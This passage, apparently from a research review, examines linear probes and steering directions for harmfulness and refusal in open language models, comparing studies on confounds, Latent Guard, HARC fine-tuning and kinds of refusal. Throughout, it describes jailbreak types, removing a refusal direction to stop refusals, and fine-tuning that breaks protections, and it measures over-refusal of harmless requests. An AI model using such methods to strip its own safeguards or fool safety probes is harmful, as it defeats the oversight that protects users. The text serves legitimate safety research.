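| CARE, w₀ alone | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, w₀ and w_z | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The ordinary probes had largely learned to detect the style. The shared direction was a few points less accurate on familiar data, but it kept most of its accuracy when the link between style and harm was reversed. Adding w_z back made the failure return, which suggests that this style-specific part had captured the link in the training data.

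The method's accuracy varied by model. When the link reversed in Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction was right only 44.5% and 51.5% of the time at the two layers tested, no better than guessing, and logistic regression did worse (33.6% and 37.2%). For toxicity, the context was the group a statement was about. When the mix of groups changed, the shared direction beat logistic regression by 79.0% to 72.6% in Ministral-3B, but only by 61.7% to 61.0% at one layer of GPT-2. The most practical result is on WildGuard prompts, which were not used in training. Gemma's shared direction scored 79.7% on them, and logistic regression scored 65.7%.

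### Harmful requests or dangerous topics?

The obvious confound for a harmfulness probe is topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-means probes in five models on 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection and 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Schwarz set each model's threshold so that 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests scored above it.

The first test used other AdvBench requests and the harmless part of XSTest, a set of questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The second used matched pairs, in which both requests concern the same topic but only one asks for harmful help. One might ask how to deploy a piece of malware and the other how to analyse it in an authorised investigation. Schwarz assembled 450 such pairs in four sets, and the main set of 70 gave these results:

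| Model | AUROC, first test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

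AUROC also fell in every model on the other three sets. The probes still responded to harm, scoring the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores differed so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same broad data, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

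The training data seem more to blame than the activations. Classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca texts, using only counts of words or letter sequences, also did well on the first test (AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987) but scored only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A classifier can therefore score well on the first test without detecting what the user wants done. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, using activations from three of the models, the probes reached 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

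That recovery shows that the activations contain something that distinguishes the two requests in a pair, but it could be partly the wording. A classifier trained on word counts from the matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding predictions from the activations did not detectably improve that score. Language models drafted the pairs, and the harmless versions may share telltale vocabulary. Schwarz also assigned all the labels alone. A language model that checked them agreed on 94% of the requests, but found the two requests similarly framed in only 72% of the pairs.

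### Harm or alarming words?

A smaller experiment gives a more favourable picture. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a harm probe on AdvBench and Alpaca in Qwen2.5-1.5B and then crossed harm with alarming vocabulary, using 120 prompts for each combination:

| Prompts | Source | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 0.982 |
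| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | Alpaca | 0.035 |

On average, harm raised the probe's score, which is a probability, by 0.85, and alarming words raised it by 0.10 (calculated here from the table). The probe is clearly not just detecting keywords. The harmful rows have nearly equal scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because probabilities flatten out near 1. If the underlying logit rose from 4 to 6, the probability would rise only from 0.982 to 0.998.

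The sources of the prompts matter more, because both harmful groups come from AdvBench, which also supplied the probe's harmful training examples, and neither harmless group does. A probe that had learned to recognise AdvBench's phrasing would produce much the same table. Kwon's check on XSTest suggests that this is partly what happened, since harmful XSTest prompts averaged only 0.49, about half the score of AdvBench prompts. The probe still separated them from harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.79, so it detected harm to some extent even when the phrasing was unfamiliar and both groups contained alarming words.

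In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of phrasing directly by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of malicious requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been over 98% accurate on the originals recognised only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded those harmless requests to break the usual pattern, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

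Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes learn superficial patterns, and add that the models themselves classify requests almost perfectly when asked. But they asked the models only about requests from standard datasets, so this result does not show that the models would have correctly classified the edited requests on which the probes failed.

### Why the results differ

The experiments test for different confounds. Kwon removed alarming words but kept AdvBench's subject matter and style, Wang and colleagues removed the danger but kept the style, and Schwarz kept the topic but changed what the user wanted to do. A probe that responded mostly to dangerous subjects and AdvBench-like phrasing, and only a little to harm itself, would do well in Kwon's test and badly in the other two. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca are probably close to this, because harm, topic and phrasing nearly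 always occur together in those datasets. In Klein's terms, ρ is close to 1, so a probe can fit the training data almost equally well by using any of the three.

If so, different training data should give different results, which Tsatsos partly tested. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. On types of XSTest prompt held out from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which also contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier to 0.64. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests there, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Balancing alarming words across harmful and harmless training prompts therefore helped with that confound but left the probes exposed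 to others.

Different thresholds explain some of the remaining disagreement. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, Kwon's flagged 12%, and those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. Kwon counted any probability above 0.5 as an alarm, while Schwarz's threshold was near the bottom of the AdvBench scores, far above the scores of most XSTest prompts. The studies also used different layers and ways of combining tokens, so their false-alarm rates are not directly comparable. A low rate on XSTest does not guarantee a low rate for professional users. Schwarz's Llama probe blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts but 69 of the 70 matched prompts.

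The way a probe combines tokens may cause errors. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for chemical and biological weapons raised false alarms on harmless technical conversations, even after training with plenty of harmless text from the same fields. They attribute this to designs in which the result depends on a few high-scoring tokens. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so a single technical term has less influence. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier designs. Schwarz's main probes took the maximum of each number in the activation over all tokens, which may have made them similarly sensitive to individual words.

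The best of Schwarz's probes trained without matched pairs also suggest that broader data help. Schwarz fitted them to the average activation over each of about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. With thresholds fixed in advance, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets, they caught as few as 56% of the harmful requests. Data, averaging and prompt format all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement.

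In comparisons between concepts, the contrast used to train each probe matters at least as much as these error rates. If a refusal probe and a harmfulness probe are both trained to separate AdvBench-style requests from Alpaca instructions, their scores could correlate highly because refusal and harmfulness are one construct, or only because both probes mainly detect dangerous topics.

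## Are refusal and harmfulness one construct or two?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe for either property can score well by detecting the other. Refusal and harmfulness are probably the best-studied pair of safety concepts, and researchers have looked for cases in which models refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

### One direction under two names

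Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched 13 open chat models for a direction that controls refusal. In each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless Alpaca instructions from the average on 128 harmful instructions. They did this at every layer and at every template token after the instruction (the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's). They then tested these candidate directions on separate prompts and kept the one that worked best at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added. On new requests, removing the chosen direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

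Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, note that others often took the refusal direction to represent harmfulness as well, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. The contrast originally used to compute it cannot justify this, because if a model refuses every harmful training prompt and answers every harmless one, "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus answered" give the same vector.

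The steering results do not show whether refusal and harmfulness are one construct or two either, because a direction that made every request look dangerous would also cause refusals. For example, Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked it for three health benefits of yoga. The model refused, and its stated reason was that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have raised the model's estimate of the danger, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified.

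### Prompts on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the decision token, which is the last of the template tokens that follow the instruction. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches either token. But models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the researchers left out the template tokens, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms between the two tokens.

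The researchers sorted plain requests, without jailbreaks, by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as two reference groups. Zhao and colleagues then checked which group the remaining requests resembled more at each token:

| Request | At the instruction's last token, closer to | At the decision token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
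| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore clustered by whether the instruction was harmful at the instruction's last token, and by the model's response at the decision token. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the instruction's last token showed the clustering by harmfulness in every model.

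Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping could also arise because the model misclassified these requests. If it accepted a harmful request because it classified it as harmless, the activation at the decision token would resemble that for a harmless request, even if that token represented only harm.

The harmfulness direction was the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the instruction's last token. The refusal direction came from the decision token. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same pair, reports that both directions use the same harmful and harmless prompts and differ only in the token. Requests that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused, therefore help to interpret the two directions but don't cause the difference between them. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions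 was only about 0.1.

### Changing the judgment or only the reply

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test could not tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" test in which the word that expresses harm is not a word of refusal. The prompt describes a request, such as making a cake, and asks whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues report these typical answers:

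| Request | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" if the direction had no effect. The bomb result is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means the request is harmless. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, it should have strengthened "Certainly".

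The refusal direction therefore does not behave like a second measure of harmfulness. However, answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it, so the direction may only raise the probability of words that often begin a refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe it as mostly a surface-level signal.

Reblitz-Richardson later tested a harm direction in a similar way. Adding it reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with a controlled steering strength and random directions for comparison, the harm direction reversed no judgments and pushed the replies towards "safe". The evidence that this direction controls judgments of harm is stronger for some models than for others.

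### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also turned the grouping by harm into a classifier, Latent Guard. It labels a request as harmful or harmless depending on which group is closer to the request's activation at the instruction's last token. They tested it on requests that the models had handled wrongly, including successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the models had refused. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

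The largest reported difference between Latent Guard and Llama Guard was on jailbreaks that use persuasion. With Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. On the other kinds of jailbreak, Latent Guard was about as good or better.

The persuasion result is useful evidence of discriminant validity. The model had complied with these harmful requests, so a perfect measure of refusal would have given all of them low scores. Latent Guard flagged 75% of them, so it must be using something other than refusal. That figure alone would be less convincing, since a classifier that flagged every prompt would catch 100% of the harmful ones, but Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that models had refused.

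Latent Guard also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, because the harmfulness signal changed little. However, their project summary reports that the internal refusal signal also changed little. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that internal signals can persist when behavior changes than that these two signals differ.

### The concept or the token?

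Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the instruction's last token and refusal at the decision token. In the terms of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, token position is the method, so the construct and the method changed together. Either change could produce a low cosine between the two directions, so the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2 is weak evidence for two constructs.

The similarity between harm and refusal directions can depend heavily on the tokens they are read from. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at a later token. When both came from the instruction token, the cosine after standardising was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson warns that this high value is nearly tautological, because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. But if that overlap makes the directions nearly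 identical at one token, the low value across tokens is weak evidence about whether the concepts differ.

Chua and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they measured both concepts at a second position. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful and benign replies. Their refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful replies, which they obtained by removing the original refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosines were:

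| Pair of directions | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Directions for different concepts at the same position are more alike than directions for the same concept at different positions. With cosines used in place of correlations, this fails the third Campbell-Fiske criterion. In most of Qwen's layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.17. These low values are weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, because the refusal directions in the prompt and in the reply had a cosine of only 0.10 at layer 12.

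The cosine of 0.69 is also higher than expected from how the directions are constructed. The average harmful reply is added when computing one direction and subtracted when computing the other. If the averages for harmful replies, benign replies and refusals were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine would be −0.5 (calculated here). The two directions may be so similar because refusals often name the danger in the request.

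Llama-3.1-8B gives more support to two constructs. Its cosine between harmfulness and refusal in the reply fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, where directions for the same concept remained aligned across positions. Chua and colleagues report that concepts separated in the reply in all five model families they tested. But they picked each model's layers with the score

(1 − |c_prompt|) × (1 − |c_reply|) × |c_harm| × |c_refusal|

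where c_prompt and c_reply are the cosines between the two concepts at each position, and c_harm and c_refusal are the cosines between positions for each concept. This score favours layers that look like two constructs. The results show that such layers exist, which is enough for a team that can choose its layer, but they do not show that the separation is typical of the model.

The instruction's last token also varies between prompts. It can be a full stop, a question mark or the word "bomb", whereas the decision token is the same in every prompt for a given model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained the prompts' scores on the harm direction. The paper therefore stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for refusal.

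Removing the average score for each last token left some signal. Harm scores from models trained with the same recipe then had a mean corrected correlation of 0.74, similar to the 0.73 to 0.80 for refusal. Agreement between training runs is evidence of reliability, but it does not show that the remaining signal is harm.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages. They built the harm direction from matched harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusal direction from replies in which the model refused or complied. The absolute cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. For individual languages at layer 11, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15.

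Language can serve as a second method. At layer 11, the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with the harm directions in the five Indian languages, which had cosines of about 0.95 with one another. Harm directions in different languages were far more alike than harm and refusal directions in the same language, the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for. Differences between languages therefore can't explain the low cosines between harm and refusal, but token position still could, because Kompella and Mahajan read harm from the prompt and refusal from the reply in every language.

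Adding the harm direction while the model wrote its reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. If the harm direction simply triggered refusal, the model would probably have refused more harmless requests, so the direction may instead strengthen a harm signal already present. The refusal direction caused a refusal in at most one of five cases, but five cases are too few to show much.

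An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that look innocent on their own. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used three such methods on three models. They derived harmfulness directions from matched harmful and harmless goals. They used the difference between successful and failed attacks, at the token that ends the user's turn, as a stand-in for refusal. All of these attacks had harmful goals, so this contrast holds harm more nearly constant than the usual comparison with Alpaca.

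The harmfulness directions and the success-or-failure directions were only weakly aligned. Harmful conversations also became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, so the attacks did not appear to work by hiding the harm from the model. But a failed attack is not always a refusal, since the model may instead give a useless answer. The success-or-failure directions were also less consistent and separated the test prompts less well than the harmfulness directions, and a noisy direction tends to have a low cosine with any other direction. Even the harmfulness directions from different attack methods had only low to moderate cosines with one another.

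### Interventions that escape the objection

Token position is less of a problem for the reply inversion test because the test does not rely on the angle between the two directions. It applies each direction to the same question and compares the effect on the same pair of answer words. If both directions measured harmfulness, one might have a weaker effect, but both should push the answer the same way. Token position may still explain why they differ, since the decision token is closer to the choice of the first word. In that case, the direction from that token represents how to reply, which is a different property from harmfulness.

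Reblitz-Richardson avoided the difference in token position by reading both scores at the decision token, one for refusal and one for moral judgment (whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of something). The cosine between the two directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. All three could arise by chance, since the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.51 in Llama and 0.42 in Qwen, so even a moderate link could go undetected at that token.

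An experiment on OLMo-3 with activation patching gives more information. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as how to embezzle an employer's money and how to look after it honestly. Patching replaces part of the activation for one request with the corresponding part for the other. Reblitz-Richardson limited the replacement to k directions associated with moral content, and calculated

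R(k) = change in the score after the limited replacement / change after the full replacement

| Directions replaced (k) | R(k) for moral judgment | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Replacing more moral directions moved the judgment score further, but the refusal score stayed at about a quarter of its full change. Replacing only the harm direction produced 0.33 of the full change in refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and not on the wider moral content that affects judgment.

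That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, which makes it an awkward model for studying refusal.

The 0.33 is more direct evidence on whether refusal and harmfulness are the same construct. Only a third of the change in the refusal score came through the harm direction, even though the requests in each pair differed mainly in harm. Either refusal also depends on other differences between the requests, or a single direction captures harm poorly.

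Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. In a similar experiment at layer 12, moral directions produced 0.85 of the full change in refusal and 0.79 of the change in judgment, while the harm direction alone produced 0.59 of the change in refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on more than harm and is harder to separate from moral judgment.

The results of removing the refusal direction fit this account. In Llama, removing it lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy near 75%. In OLMo, removing it cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the accuracy of moral judgments by only two points. Qwen's refusal score was also higher than its score for the harm direction (0.54 against 0.38), but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal followed moral content as broadly as judgment did. For GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson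 had only correlational evidence, which pointed to harm.

Together, the intervention results suggest that refusal and harmfulness are two constructs, and that harmfulness is one cause of refusal. Their scores can still correlate very highly in ordinary use, because models refuse most harmful requests.

### When jailbreaks and training change the relation

Jailbreaks can weaken that correlation. Zhao and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks generally had low refusal scores, but some still had high harmfulness scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found high harmfulness and low refusal scores for prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted character, and the reverse for prompts that an attacking model had reworded. Requests disguised as programming tasks scored low on both.

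The reworded prompts show that the scores can separate in both directions, but they also cast doubt on whether the refusal score measures refusal, because it was high even though the model complied. The reply-side refusal score was also high while the model was giving harmful answers to the character and reworded prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the reply. The score may also partly measure harmful content, as the 0.69 in Qwen suggests.

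Their remedy, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), is a fine-tuning method that makes the two scores rise together. For a harmful prompt, it adds the penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where each p is the cosine between the activation and the concept's direction, and m is a target. In an illustrative case with m at 0.5, a jailbreak with a harmfulness score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.3, all of it from refusal. Training therefore raises the refusal score. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive score. HARC uses similar penalties on the reply, trains the model to write explicit refusals, and limits changes to its harmless answers.

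The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is the average over four kinds of jailbreak, and the refusal figures are for harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
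| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, while HARC made refusal follow harmfulness more closely. HARC helped least against requests disguised as code, where attack success fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Neither the refusal score nor the harmfulness score was high for these requests, so there was little for HARC to strengthen.

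HARC also changed what the probes measure. In the prompt, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama, 21 to 24 in Qwen) and stayed high in later ones. In the reply, harmfulness and refusal scores plotted against each other moved onto a single diagonal for harmful requests and for the character and reworded jailbreaks. The two probes would therefore give much less distinct information after this training, even though the model had become safer. Llama's earlier layers changed little, but harmfulness and refusal were most closely aligned around layer 12 before training, so moving the probes to earlier layers would not necessarily restore the distinction.

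Less targeted training can also affect how well harmfulness directions steer a model. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of checkpoints, reports that directions from late in pretraining had modest effects when added to the finished chat model, while directions from any checkpoint after pretraining steered it much more effectively. A direction that separates harmful from harmless text may therefore exist before it has much influence on replies.

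A team that has shown that its refusal and harmfulness probes are distinct needs to repeat the test after further training, even a small amount. Chua and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the weights could break HARC's protection by training on about 160 harmful examples. Such training may also undo the link between the refusal and harmfulness scores.

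## Are different kinds of refusal distinct inside the model?

Models refuse harmful requests, but they also decline to transcribe a recording they cannot hear, to answer a question that lacks a crucial detail, or to discuss a topic that a government censors. Comparing refusal with harmfulness treats all of these as a single behavior. If they have little in common inside the model, a probe trained on harmful requests measures only the first kind, and calling it a "refusal probe" could lead readers into the jingle fallacy of assuming that different things are the same because they share a name.

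### Eleven refusal directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts from four datasets. SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, supplied four sets: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. WildGuardMix supplied a general safety set and XSTest another. The remaining five came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. One of these covers safety, and the other four need not involve any harm:

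- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person with a body and a past
- incomplete requests, which leave out information the model needs
- indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer
- unsupported requests, which call for abilities the model lacks, such as transcribing audio

Each direction is the average activation on 32 prompts that the model refused minus the average on 32 harmless prompts that it answered, at a token near the end of the prompt. The study covers Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, but the published table of cosines is for Gemma only. Its values range from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise explains little of this spread, because directions built from different samples of the same set had average cosines of at least 0.97. (The hate speech and advice sets have only 50 prompts each, so their samples of 32 must overlap, which inflates those two figures.)

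The XSTest set that Joad and colleagues call "over-refusal" contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones, according to their appendix. That makes it closer to another safety set than to a set of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, which is what the name suggests. In a separate analysis, they compared harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the ordinary refusal direction.

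The measure of over-refusal fails a test of convergent validity, which weakens the case that over-refusal is a different construct from ordinary refusal. Over-refusal directions from two sources had a cosine of 0.15 with each other, while the one from XSTest had a cosine of 0.53 with the ordinary refusal direction. The XSTest direction is based on only 23 refused prompts. The 0.53 also fits better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the decision token.

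### The kind of refusal or the dataset?

The cosine table can serve as a rough multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the kinds of refusal as traits and the datasets as methods. These averages are calculated here from the published values:

| Directions compared | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench kinds with one another | 6 | 0.81 |
| CoCoNot kinds with one another | 10 | 0.64 |
| CoCoNot safety with the other CoCoNot kinds | 4 | 0.64 |
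| CoCoNot safety with SORRY-Bench kinds | 4 | 0.85 |
| Other CoCoNot kinds with SORRY-Bench kinds | 16 | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix safety with CoCoNot safety | 1 | 0.66 |
| WildGuardMix safety with the other CoCoNot kinds | 4 | 0.24 |

Refusal directions seem to depend more on the kind of refusal than on the dataset. CoCoNot's safety direction is much more similar to the SORRY-Bench directions (0.85) than to the other directions from CoCoNot (0.64). The difference is small when general safety refusal across two datasets (0.66) is compared with different kinds of refusal within CoCoNot (0.64 on average), but Joad and colleagues also found that the directions cluster by kind of refusal and not by dataset.

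The choice of harmless prompts makes all of these figures harder to interpret. Every direction except the XSTest one uses WildGuardMix's harmless prompts as the baseline to subtract, and a shared baseline alone can produce a cosine of 0.5 between unrelated concepts. The 0.48 between the non-safety CoCoNot kinds and SORRY-Bench is therefore no evidence that they share a refusal mechanism. The CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench directions also include any difference in style between those datasets and WildGuardMix. That difference cancels in WildGuardMix's own safety direction, which may be why its cosine with CoCoNot's safety direction is only 0.66.

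The most informative comparison is between the WildGuardMix direction and each of the five CoCoNot directions. Its cosine is 0.66 with the safety direction and between 0.13 and 0.31 with the other four. All five share the same CoCoNot style and baseline, so neither can easily explain the gap, and safety refusals do seem to differ from the other refusals. But the 0.66 fails the strict third Campbell-Fiske criterion, because CoCoNot's safety direction has higher cosines with the indeterminate (0.72) and unsupported (0.69) directions from its own dataset.

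There is much less evidence for distinct kinds of safety refusal. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, although the two sets of prompts share a dataset. Only one pair in the table clearly measures the same kind of refusal in two datasets, and the table gives cosines between directions, not correlations between scores. A proper matrix would need several datasets for each kind of refusal, matched harmless prompts, and scores from all eleven probes on the same texts.

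### The same trade-off in different words

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction, using 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They report nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals for every direction. At the strength used in their main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups whichever direction they added. That result is weak evidence that the directions have the same effect, since any two directions look alike once the model refuses almost everything.

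Weaker steering is more informative. In Gemma, the humanizing direction at a strength of 60 and the crime direction at a strength of 30 each caused refusals of 66% of the harmless prompts. The model then refused 100% and 98% of the prompts it should refuse. One direction needed twice the strength, but the trade-off was the same. Llama was less uniform. At a strength of 1, the averages (calculated here) were:

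| Steering in Llama | Refused when it should | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 26.0% |
| Four non-safety directions | 50.5% | 31.5% |
| Seven safety directions | 58.0% | 31.3% |

For the same number of unwanted refusals, the safety directions produced about twice the gain. With 100 prompts in each group, the difference is only suggestive, but it is evidence against treating the directions as interchangeable.

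The wording of the refusals changed more clearly. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it was not sure what the user meant. A judge model sorted 25 of Gemma's replies for each direction. For the humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported directions, 92% to 100% of the replies cited Gemma's own limitations, while for all seven safety directions, most cited harm, law or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where even the humanizing and indeterminate directions most often produced safety refusals.

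Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. In Gemma, removing any one of ten directions made the model answer at most 4% of the prompts it had refused, and removing the crime direction made it answer 14%. Removing a direction derived from 32 other WildGuardMix prompts, selected using the dataset's own refusal labels, made Gemma answer 96% of the safety prompts it had refused but only 25% of the non-safety ones. In Qwen the figures were 92% and 76%. Safety refusals therefore depend more on this direction than non-safety refusals do, especially in Gemma.

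Part of Joad and colleagues' evidence for a common component of refusal is that directions built from a mixture of all eleven sets can overturn refusals. They say in their summary that such a direction overturned 81% of refusals in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. But in their appendix, the 87% comes from the direction built from WildGuardMix alone, and the 81% comes from the best of five samples limited to short questions with clear-cut refusals. Directions built from even mixtures overturned an average of 46% in Gemma and 35% in Qwen.

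### A shared core of features?

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each set of prompts, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless, answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. The researchers describe these shared features as a reusable core of refusal, accompanied by specialized features for matters such as audio transcription, exact predictions or anonymous threats.

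The size of that core is doubtful. Most features are zero at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may have been more active on refused prompts. Features tied at zero would then fill the rest of each list, and the same ones could appear in every list. The overlap also doesn't match how similar the directions are. At layer 20, CoCoNot safety and help with crimes share 789 features and have a cosine of 0.89, while humanizing requests and help with crimes share more features (944) but have a cosine of only 0.41.

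A smaller test gives better support. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each set and steered the model with that average. Refusals rose much as they had with the original directions, while random features had far weaker effects. So a few features are enough to cause refusal, but this does not show that all kinds of refusal use the same ones.

The features' names don't reliably describe what the features represent. A language model named feature 7137 differently depending on which examples it was given. Given examples from all the datasets, it named the feature after requests with missing input. Given only crime prompts, it chose malware and the exposure of private information, and given only unsupported requests, it chose translating attached media. The feature may represent something these topics have in common, or it may respond to several unrelated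 things.

### Distinct when read, merged when steered

Two directions can produce very different scores and still have the same effect on refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along a direction g is large enough. Two kinds of refusal have the directions

r₁ = (g + s₁) / √2 and r₂ = (g + s₂) / √2

where g, s₁ and s₂ have length one and are at right angles. The component g decides whether the model refuses, while s₁ and s₂ reflect the reason and affect only the wording. The cosine between r₁ and r₂ is 0.5.

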